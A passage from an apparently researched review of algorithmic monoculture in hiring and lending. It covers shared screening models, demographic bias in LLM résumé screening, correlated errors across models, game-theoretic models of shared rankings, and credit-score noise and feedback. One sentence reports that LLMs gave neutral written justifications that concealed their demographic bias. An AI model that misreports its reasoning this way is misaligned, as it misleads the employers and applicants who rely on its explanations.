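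Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra repetition may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. Their comparison with Kline and colleagues' invented applicants is weaker than it looks, because those applicants did not keep the same strengths and weaknesses from one employer to the next. Kline's team assigned schools and work histories at random, and Bommasani's team counted two applications as one person's if they matched on name and a short list of other traits. A real applicant with a thin work history has it wherever she applies, so independent human recruiters might well all reject her. Kline's team also filled in any personality tests with passing answers, which removed the stage where a product like pymetrics would screen applicants. The comparison confirms that the baseline works when decisions are unrelated, but it can't show how often human recruiters would reject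 the same real people.

The experiment is more useful on group disparities. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively White names. The gap varied greatly between companies, and the most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A Black applicant therefore has a better chance at some companies than at others. If the companies all bought the same model, this variation could shrink, which could help or hurt Black applicants.

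Bommasani and colleagues also compare their 10.62% with an estimate by Kline's team that employers discriminate against Black names in at least 7% of jobs. But the 7% covers only jobs where the name itself changed the outcome, while the 10.62% is the share of positions with a large gap in pass rates, whatever its cause.

### Would more applications help?

To find out what would have happened if people had applied more widely, the researchers had pymetrics rerun its models on a random sample of applicants. This produced usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 models, or 11%.

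Nobody applies for 495 kinds of job, so the researchers also built a more realistic set of models for each person. It contained the models the person had actually faced, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with those. This raised the average from 1.23 models per person to 145. They then drew models at random from each set and found that a person would need to face 25 before the risk of failing them all fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' outcomes were independent.

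This is the paper's best evidence that the models' decisions agree. Every draw is a different model, so nobody can fail twice by being assessed by the same one again. It also shows that everyone in the sample would eventually have been recommended for a job if they had kept applying, so Pymetrics' models did not divide people into the employable and the unemployable. The recommendation might not have been for a job the person wanted, and it would only have put the application in front of a recruiter. The results also do not establish the effect on the labour market as a whole, because someone else may fill the job that a rejected applicant misses.

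### Group bias in language models that read résumés

Pymetrics scored applicants on games, and its records end in 2022. Many employers now use large language models to read résumés. Researchers have tested these models for repeated rejection and group disparities too, mostly in simulations rather than on real hiring records.

Researchers usually test a model for bias by showing it two versions of one résumé that differ only in the name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of applicants per model, following the design of Kline's experiment. GPT-3.5, from 2023, advanced White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names and men 1.92 points more often than women. None of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White or male names. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8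 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

The gaps can grow when the task is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) told models not to discriminate, then added details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Models that had looked neutral in a simple test now selected Black and female candidates for interviews more often, with gaps of up to 12 percentage points. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

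Karvonen and Marks also found proxy discrimination. They took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. That line alone produced a racial gap. Differences in prestige and other features of the colleges could also have contributed, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the part of the model's internal activity that represents race. Deleting names is therefore a weak safeguard when the rest of the résumé also indicates race.

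A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for her. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five mostly older models on 2,484 résumés and found a similar pay gap. All five estimated salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Part of that gap came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they used identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four in the role of a senior expert.

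*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that job adverts written in assertive, stereotypically masculine language lowered female candidates' scores, while warmer, more cooperative language partly reversed the effect.

Across these experiments, the direction of the bias depends on the model, the decision and the wording, which is evidence against the common assumption that language models simply repeat old prejudices against women and Black applicants. An employer therefore cannot infer the direction from a published test of a different set-up. Favouring Black or female applicants is still unequal treatment, and a vendor's model update could reverse the direction without any client noticing.

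### Do different language models reject the same people?

Employers may not avoid a monoculture by choosing different language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They rated some of the pairs by hand and counted the differences between the models' ratings and their own as errors. The errors were strongly correlated even between models from different companies, and more accurate models had more similar errors.

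They then simulated a market in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same model, the share would be 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, it was around 20%, so variety helped a good deal, but much less than independent rankings would have. Some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job, since every firm was filling the same one.

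In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of this agreement by comparing ten open language models from different developers before and after post-training. Developers first train a base model to predict large amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give better answers. Each version chose which of two invented candidates to call back, in 76 occupations, while the researchers varied one candidate's race, gender and age.

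A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If the models were independent and each had an even chance of preferring either candidate, this would happen about 1% of the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of candidates, and the post-trained versions excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase seems to come from better judgement, because post-training made the models give more weight to how well a candidate's skills and experience matched the job. When every employer's software gets better at identifying the stronger candidate, every employer tends to reject the weaker one.

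All ten post-trained models preferred younger candidates, and the bias had grown during post-training in eight of them. As a result, the models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones. The shifts on race and gender were smaller and came largely from a few models. These percentages may not carry over to commercial screening, because a forced choice between two short profiles probably magnifies small preferences and the models were small enough to fit on a single chip. But the shared direction of the bias is a reason for concern, because an older applicant who faced these ten models would meet the same preference at every one. In Kline's experiment, by contrast, employers contacted applicants over 40 only 0.6 percentage points less often than younger ones, and the gap varied from company to company.

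## Whether a shared hiring algorithm is worse for the labour market as a whole

A shared screening tool can reject the same person repeatedly, but each job she misses may go to someone else. The effect on the labour market as a whole depends on how many people end up in work and whether employers find the best workers. Hiring records such as those of pymetrics show whom the tool recommended but not who was hired, so most of what researchers know about this effect comes from mathematical models.

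### Two firms and one good ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even in ordinary conditions. The term "monoculture" comes from farming and suggests a narrower risk, that something unexpected, such as a pest, will destroy a region's only crop.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a ranking from a vendor. The recruiters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but if both firms buy it, they get the same list with the same mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

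Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0. In the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is divided by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let the factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the vendor. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, and the vendor 59.5%. The table shows the average value of each hire.

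| Rankings used | First firm's hire | Second firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own | 71.4 | 52.7 | 124.1 |
| First uses its own, second uses the vendor's | 71.4 | 53.9 | 125.3 |
| First uses the vendor's, second uses its own | 73.3 | 51.6 | 124.9 |
| Both firms use the vendor's | 73.3 | 50.0 | 123.3 |

If a firm's rival uses the vendor, the firm gains 1.9 points by switching to the vendor too when it hires first, and loses 1.6 when it hires second. It is equally likely to hire first or second, so it gains on average by switching. If the rival uses its own recruiter, the firm gains 1.9 points by switching when it hires first and 1.2 when it hires second. The vendor's ranking is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms buy it, and together they hire weaker candidates than if neither had.

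The second firm loses for two reasons. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the firm's own first choice is better on average than the vendor's second choice, so a firm that uses the same list as its rival gives up a useful second opinion. Second, a more accurate rival is more likely to have already hired the best candidate. Each firm considers its own gain from the vendor's ranking but not the harm to its rival. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever a ranking model has both features, there is some vendor ranking, more accurate than the recruiters, that both firms will adopt even though together they would do better with their own recruiters.

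However, the trap exists in this example only if the vendor puts the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a better vendor, the total is higher when both firms use it. The loss is small, at about 0.7%. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples, it is about 4% for two firms with normally distributed errors, and with three firms the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking has no effect. With 15 candidates and errors that follow a Laplace distribution, a firm can do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. But if a bad hire can cost more than they produce, a shared ranking can turn a positive total into a negative one.

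The gap is larger when the shared information is no more accurate than the alternatives. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of all job seekers are highly productive and two firms have jobs for half of them. If one firm's software reads CVs and the other's reads cover letters, 73% of the people they hire are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same documents.

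### Many firms, and applicants with preferences

In a real market there are many employers, and applicants choose between offers. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, add both features. Their firms have a fixed number of jobs, fewer than the number of applicants, and each firm sees an applicant's true value *v* plus an error *X*. Each firm sets its cut-off so that its jobs are just filled, and applicants take the firm they like best among those that accept them. An applicant finds a job if:

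- with one shared score: *v* + *X* > shared-score cut-off
- with separate scores from *m* firms: *v* + the largest of *X*₁, …, *X*ₘ > separate-score cut-off

When firms score applicants separately, an applicant needs a high enough score from only one of them. With many firms, the largest overestimate each applicant receives is about the same size. Differences in true value then decide who gets a job, so the market hires almost only the best applicants even though each firm's estimates are inaccurate. With a shared score, a strong applicant who gets one low estimate is rejected by every firm. This advantage of separate scores requires that very large errors be rare. If they are common enough, a single extreme overestimate can win someone a job, and hiring under separate scores becomes almost random.

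Peng and Garg also find two benefits of a shared score. Anyone who passes the cut-off passes it at every firm, so everyone who is hired gets her first choice of firm. Extra applications also bring no advantage, whereas with separate scores each one is another chance to be scored too high by mistake. This matters for fairness because people with more money can often apply more widely. In American college admissions, for example, applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

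They tested these predictions in simulated markets built from census data, in which models trained on different personal details predicted who had a high income. In Texas, a market with five different models was more accurate than all five single-model markets in 47 of 50 comparisons. In California this happened in only 19 of 50, possibly because the models' errors did not fit the theorem's assumption. In all 50 Texas comparisons, applicants got employers they liked better when the firms shared a model.

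The benefit of more accurate models can also outweigh the harm from their similarity. When Kim and colleagues simulated such a market with language models, employers got the best hires by using the newest models, which were both more accurate and more alike than a random selection of models. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) finds that agreement between employers' rankings makes the market work better for candidates overall, but may increase inequality if employers agree more about one group than another.

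### The moral objection

Philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also co-wrote the pymetrics study, and law professor Deborah Hellman object to shared algorithms on moral grounds. In their 2022 argument, they first concede that an employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces may be foolish but does not wrong the people he rejects, because he has no duty to them to run his business well.

Creel and Hellman object to an arbitrary rule once a whole sector applies it. They argue that work and credit determine so much of what people can do with their lives that shutting someone out of either requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even an accurate rule, which serves the employers' aims, may not justify so great a harm to one person. The objection therefore covers tools that are accurate on average and tools that treat racial groups equally, since these can still misjudge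 the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman would add some randomness to selection so that the mistakes fall on different people.

This claim is about what society owes to individuals, so a finding that shared algorithms produce good hires would not refute it. But the claim assumes that other arrangements would exclude fewer people.

### Are more people left without jobs?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) challenges that assumption. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 model, but in this paper he and the philosopher Brian Hedden mostly defend shared algorithms. They consider firms that rank all the candidates and hire from the top. A candidate who comes second at one firm is first in line at the next, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the number of people left without a job is fixed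 too.

Their example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Suppose nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

- **One shared ranking.** There are six possible rankings. C is left without a job in the two that put C last, which is 2 of 6.
- **Two separate rankings.** There are 36 possible pairs. C is left without a job if Firm 1 ranks A first (2 rankings) and Firm 2 puts B above C (3 rankings), which makes 6 pairs. The same happens in 6 more pairs where Firm 1 ranks B first and Firm 2 puts A above C. The total is 12 of 36.

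Each person's risk of missing out is one in three in both cases, because one of three interchangeable people always misses out. The example shows that sharing a ranking does not by itself raise anyone's risk, but it leaves out differences in quality between candidates. In the earlier example, with candidates worth 100, 50 and 0, one person is also always left without a job, but that person is the best candidate 12.9% of the time when both firms use the vendor and 11.6% of the time when each uses its own recruiter.

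The argument also applies to the earlier comparison of four employers that each reject half of their applicants, which left out the number of jobs. Suppose 1,000 people apply to all four, and there are 500 jobs in total. If the employers' scores were unrelated, about 940 people would pass at least one employer's cut-off, far more than there are jobs. The employers would have to raise their cut-offs until each passed only about 16% of applicants. About half of the applicants would then be rejected by all four (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), and 500 people would still have no job.

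Creel might answer that applicants deserve a chance to have a human consider them, even if they do not get the job. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview can give someone practice and confidence, but they see little value in passing a screen if no job follows. Their doubt about screening seems right for an applicant who never learns that she passed.

They are less sure about the effect on groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the very bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude a whole group, while separate algorithms with different biases might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination is easier to find and fix when one algorithm determines the results.

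### What a shared ranking fails to learn

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the loss of information. They accept that several separate algorithms can pick better people than a single algorithm of similar quality, because the separate algorithms together contain more independent evidence.

They also accept that a shared algorithm may explore too little. Suppose employers choose between two kinds of candidate and always pick the kind with the better record so far. If the better kind has an unlucky start, employers who share one record may never try it again. If groups of employers keep separate records, each group has its own chance of discovering the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to be wrong about which kind is better if employers share a record.

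Hiring limits this problem, because firms cannot all hire the same person and most have to go further down the list. In a simulation of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms that started with separate information still hired better people than firms that started with the same information, and fewer candidates were misjudged at the end.

Their answer is an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many algorithms. In their simulations, firms that shared an ensemble hired better people than firms with separate algorithms, because every decision used all the information. The improvement comes from averaging, which reduces error most when the errors are independent. If 25 estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.1. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation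 is about 0.36, and real models tend to make similar mistakes.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. One vendor may use a personality test and another may search social media, and a central provider would have to pay for both. Including the judgement of every firm's hiring managers might defeat the purpose of automation. An ensemble also would not resolve Creel and Hellman's objection, since the people it misjudges would still face the same mistake everywhere, though there should be fewer of them.

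### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) study firms that choose their own rankings. They show that at an equilibrium, where no firm can do better by changing its ranking alone, the total value of the hires is at least half of the best total the firms could achieve with the rankings available. This holds for any number of firms and any mix of private and shared rankings. (Robert Kleinberg is not the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

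The proof compares the people hired at equilibrium with those hired under the best arrangement. At equilibrium, some of the people hired under the best arrangement will already have gone to an earlier firm. If they account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total must also be at least half of it, because it includes them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total is still available when the firms' turns come, and each firm could expect to get at least its share of that by switching to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. Since no firm would gain by switching, the equilibrium total must again be at least half of the best total.

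The result depends on several conditions:

- Each firm hires one person, and the firms choose in random order.
- A candidate is worth the same to every firm, and never less than nothing.
- The different rankings make independent errors.
- For any two candidates, each ranking is at least as likely to put the better one ahead as behind, wherever it places everyone else.

Systematic bias can violate the last condition. If the right order is only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the equilibrium total. The equilibrium total is therefore guaranteed to be at least 50% of the best total when δ is 0, but only 39% when δ is 0.2 and 20% when δ is 0.5. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

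The result, which Kleinberg and colleagues call reassuring, rules out a collapse in the quality of hiring when its conditions hold. It would still be true if the labour market lost 40% of the value of its hires. The guarantee concerns value to employers, so it does not protect any particular applicant.

### How far the replies reach real screening

Real screening tools often have fixed cut-offs. Hedden and Raghavan concede that, with a fixed cut-off, more people get jobs when firms use separate algorithms, but object that this simply assumes there are more jobs. They are probably right in the case of pymetrics. Its software recommended about 1,400 people for the average position, so the number of openings, not the cut-off, probably determined how many people its clients hired. But in an occupation with few applicants, the same cut-off could leave jobs empty.

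Jobs can also stay empty because firms pursue the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies firms that share a score and can interview only a limited number of applicants. In one example, two firms can each interview 20% of the pool, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant's score is her chance of passing an interview. If both firms interview the top 20%, together they hire 18% of the pool. If they divide the top 40% between them, they hire 32%. The number of people in work is therefore not always fixed, though firms with empty jobs could hold another round of interviews.

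Firms would benefit from dividing up the applicants, but each would need to know whom its rivals were interviewing. Baek and colleagues find that a firm might need hundreds of observations to learn this from its own hiring history, so they recommend that the shared platform tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

Handing the decision to AI agents may not solve the problem. Ballestero and colleagues asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from another player of the same kind. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. Naming cities is very different from hiring, but the result weakens the argument that competition will lead firms to look for overlooked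 candidates, at least if they leave the search to similar models.

Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms can also leave the same person out year after year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each firm hires only its top candidate. B gets no job, and still gets none if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

How often employers reassess people may matter more than how many algorithms they use. In the example with CVs and cover letters, 31% of highly productive people are left without a job when the firms read the same documents, and 27% when they read different ones. Suppose jobs last a year and everyone then reapplies. If the scores never change, the same people miss out every year. If the errors are different each year, only about 3% and 2% respectively miss out three years in a row.

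By this reasoning, the rule that let pymetrics reuse an applicant's game results for 330 days deserves as much attention as the company's number of clients. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to changes such as new qualifications and recent work performance. But a person without a job has no recent work performance, so an early mistake about them could still last.

The argument that relies on fixed numbers is weaker for loans. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lenders, like employers, have roughly fixed amounts to give out. But a lender that approves everyone whose default risk is below its break-even point has no set number of loans to make. If all lenders share a score that overstates an applicant's risk, the loan she should have received may not go to anyone else.

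## How credit scores shape later data and spread to jobs, housing and insurance

A lender that refuses a good borrower rarely learns that she would have repaid, and the refusal leaves her with fewer repayments to show the next lender. Some good borrowers are refused more often than others, partly because credit scores predict their repayment less precisely.

### Noisier scores for poorer and minority borrowers

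Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured the difference using credit-bureau records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, on people who had applied for mortgages. Refused applicants had no mortgage to repay, so the researchers looked at each applicant's other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, and applied the usual label of falling 90 days behind within two years.

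The study's main measure of precision was the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who repaid above a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Random ranking would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. This means the score put such pairs in the wrong order about 14% of the time for non-minority applicants and 20% for minority applicants. The AUC was 0.787 for the lowest quarter of applicants by income and 0.868 for the rest.

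A less precise score can change who gets a loan even if two groups are equally good at repaying. Suppose that true quality as a borrower has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that each score is true quality plus random noise. The score's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from true quality. Let it be 0.8 for group A, whose members have long credit records, and 0.5 for group B, whose members have short ones. A sensible lender trusts a noisy score less, and if everything is normally distributed its best estimate of an applicant's quality is:

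estimate = reliability × score

The standard deviation of the estimates is the square root of their reliability, or 0.89 for group A and 0.71 for group B. Group B's estimates therefore cluster more closely around the average, with fewer very high or very low ones.

| Cut-off | Truly above it, each group | Group A passes | Group B passes | Good applicants refused, A | Good applicants refused, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
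| One standard deviation above the mean | 16% | 13% | 8% | 36% | 67% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 84% | 87% | 92% | under 4% | under 4% |

With the strict cut-off, the lender refuses two-thirds of the group B applicants who deserve a loan, compared with about a third in group A. With the lenient cut-off, group B gets more loans than group A, and the noise mostly hurts the lender, which approves 67% of the bad risks in group B and 36% of those in group A. Noise therefore hurts a group most where credit is hard to get, and can even help it where nearly everyone gets a loan, at least until borrowers default.

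Blattner and Nelson put the approval rate for minority applicants in the American mortgage market at about 35%, against more than 50% for other applicants. To estimate how much of this gap came from noise, they needed to know how risky the applicants just above the lenders' cut-off were. Banks lend more freely shortly before regulators examine them under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages lending in poorer areas, so Blattner and Nelson estimated this risk from how the extra borrowers repaid.

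From this and other data they estimated that the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. If the scores had been equally precise, the approval rate for minority applicants would have risen by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half the increase would have come from lenders refusing fewer people whose true risk was acceptable.

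Equally precise credit scores would have raised the approval rate for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, so the often-repeated finding that equal precision would halve disparities does not extend to approvals for this group. Better information would have helped lenders find good borrowers among them, but it would also have exposed bad risks that lenders were approving. The variation in lending before bank examinations also gave weaker evidence for low-income applicants than for minority applicants. Both estimates assume a competitive market and leave every other difference between the groups unchanged.

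### Short records and better models

One possible cause of the noise is a badly fitted model. If missed payments meant something different for minority borrowers, a single formula for everyone would misjudge them. US law bars lenders from using race in a score, even after the 2026 change to federal credit-discrimination rules, but researchers can test what would happen without the ban. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They then tried training separate models for each group and giving the smaller group more weight. Neither change narrowed the gap in precision much, even with advanced machine learning.

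The contents of the files mattered much more. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also more likely to have a past default, which makes future behaviour harder to predict, and less likely to have had a mortgage. Such differences explained about half of the gap in precision.

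Most of the other half arose among people with no record of default. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files often omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes their first default harder to predict from any record. If so, longer files would close only part of the gap.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) are more hopeful about better models. In *Credit Scores*, they compared a widely used score with a machine-learning model and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those it rated low. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it worked better with poor data, and these groups' standing improved. Their study and Blattner and Nelson's partly address different questions, since a new model can help a group without making its scores as precise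 as everyone else's. But the findings also differ on how much scoring can improve, because Blattner and Nelson's best models performed only about as well as the commercial score.

A more accurate score can also need different cut-offs in different places. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) note the concern that scores which predict default better overall may still harm protected groups. They study predictions tailored to lower-income areas.

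A credit score can understate Black borrowers' average risk, so none of this means that scores are too low for minority borrowers on average. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell behind on a debt in the next four years, compared with 47% of White and 39% of Asian people.

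That finding is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's. In their simulations, noise alone can produce such a pattern when groups differ in their true default rates. In a group with a higher default rate, a good score from a noisy file is more likely to be an overestimate. A reliable borrower with a thin file is still at a disadvantage, because the lender cannot distinguish her from riskier people with the same score.

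### Loans that were never made

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Its data therefore include outcomes only for the people its system accepted, a problem known as selective labels, so the lender can't see which rejections were mistakes.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public records from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of the 390,644 applications from 2012 that the study kept, LendingClub issued loans on 53,367 and refused 337,277. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of the loans, or 16%. The default rate across all applications would have been 2% if none of the refused applicants had defaulted, and 89% if all of them had. Repayment records alone cannot narrow this range, because they cover only the loans that were issued.

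Retraining on new data does not necessarily help, as an example adapted from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows. Suppose 90% of applicants rent their homes, 10% own them, and all would repay. The lender's model has a single weight, which can be zero or can count in favour of owners and against renters. With data on all applicants, the best weight is zero. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it accepts only owners. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises the weight to the highest value the model allows. The lender's data now seem to confirm its rule perfectly, although they leave out the renters, who are 90% of the applicants who would repay.

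Lenders have long known about this problem, and many use "reject inference" methods to fill in the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that these methods reweight the data on accepted borrowers or extrapolate from them. The methods can go wrong if refused applicants differ from accepted ones in ways the file does not show, for example because a loan officer refused some of them over something noticed in an interview.

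Valdrighi and colleagues propose a more cautious method. The lender specifies a range for each refused applicant's probability of repayment, then trains the model against the worst case within those ranges. In a simulated lending market, the results were close to those of a lender that could see every outcome. The method works best when the ranges are narrow, but the lender may not know enough to make them narrow.

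The most direct solution is to lend to people the model would reject. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes an experiment in which a lending platform approved every application for three weeks. The platform had previously approved about 37% of first applications. The experiment gave the researchers repayment outcomes for all applicants, including those the platform would normally have turned away.

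Blattner made a similar suggestion when speaking to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and said that some financial technology companies already lend in order to learn. If each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $6,000, as in the earlier example, lending to a hundred people who each have a 20% chance of default loses $40,000 on average. A lender might accept that loss to improve its model, but its competitors would benefit too if the repayments appeared in the new borrowers' credit files.

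### Whether early refusals have lasting effects

A borrower who is refused credit still has little credit history, so her next score is imprecise and strict lenders are more likely to refuse her again. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after the economists' term for unemployment that persists long after its original cause. They offer it as a likely consequence of their findings and do not measure it.

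Gaps in credit scores persist. Bakker and colleagues found that the average gap between White and Black Americans was 95 points at age 25 and 92 at age 60. They also followed people who were 23 to 30 in 2008 and found that the gap between the second-lowest and second-highest fifths by score was 134 points that year and 122 in 2020.

But the same study gives reasons to doubt that early refusals explain most of the gap between groups. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference by race, parents' income or hometown, and young adults in different groups open accounts at similar rates. The groups differ much more in missed payments. By age 30, 73% of Black people and 36% of White people had a debt at least 90 days overdue on their credit reports. These debts most often came from unpaid bills for services such as phones, television, electricity and gas, which can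 appear in a credit file even if no one has granted a loan.

Bakker and colleagues also compared people who moved between areas at different ages as children. They attribute more than half of the differences in missed payments between hometowns to where people grew up. Income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the gaps between groups. A low score may still worsen a bad start by making borrowing more expensive, but much of the persistence seems to come from circumstances that predate the first score.

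### When the price changes the risk

Lenders also affect the outcomes they do observe. If a model predicts that a borrower is risky, the lender charges her a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. This is performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the outcome or the population it predicts.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Let *D*(θ) be the population, including its outcomes, that results when an organisation uses the model. The loss ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on one person *Z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the population that the model itself produces:

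PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Ordinary machine learning minimises the average loss on a fixed population. In credit scoring, changing the model's parameters θ alters both its predictions and the population on which they are tested.

Many organisations respond to changing data by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

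ε < γ / β

where ε limits how far the population shifts for each unit of change in the parameters. The other two numbers describe the loss. γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or data change. In plain terms, people's outcomes must not react too strongly to changes in the model. If they do, retraining may never settle.

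Suppose that 10% of borrowers would default at the lender's lowest interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted default raises the actual rate of default by 0.3 points through higher prices:

actual default rate = 10% + 0.3 × predicted default rate

A lender that first predicts a 10% default rate sees 13% of borrowers default. It retrains, predicts 13% and sees 13.9%. After a few more rounds, the predicted and actual rates meet at about 14.3%. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles whenever ε is below 1. Here ε is 0.3. If ε were 1.2, the predictions would climb from 10% to 22%, then 36%, and eventually reach 100%.

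The stable model is accurate, since it predicts that 14.3% of borrowers will default and 14.3% do. A lender checking it against the data would find nothing wrong, although about 4 of every 100 borrowers default only because of the interest rate they are charged. The stable model also doesn't have the smallest possible error. If the lender predicted that nobody would default and charged everyone the lowest rate, 10% would default and the average squared error would be 0.100, compared with 0.122 for the stable model. The lender might still prefer the stable model, because the lowest rate may not cover its losses.

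Interest rates also affect who borrows. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a market in which higher rates drive away low-risk borrowers, who can often find cheaper credit elsewhere. The remaining borrowers are riskier, so the next model predicts a higher risk of default even if no individual has become more likely to default. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) points out that a loan can also change a borrower's own risk. It may lower her risk of default by helping her through a bad month, or raise it by adding to her debts.

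The lending tests in these recent papers are simulations, and none of the papers follows a real lender through several rounds of retraining. But experiments with real borrowers support one part of the theory, that interest rates affect default. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Interest Rates and Consumer Credit in South Africa* describes a lender for which higher rates would have been unprofitable, because fewer people would have borrowed and more of those who did would have defaulted.

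The effect can be modest, however. In a large randomised experiment with a credit card for new borrowers in Mexico, cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points reduced default over 26 months by 2.5 points, from about 19%. Losing a job had an effect about seven times as large. If each point of predicted default added one point to the interest rate, these results would imply an ε of roughly 0.08, and a lender with the 10% starting rate above would settle at about 10.9%. On these figures, a spiral of rising prices and defaults is unlikely, but a small overcharge could well persist.

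### Alternative data

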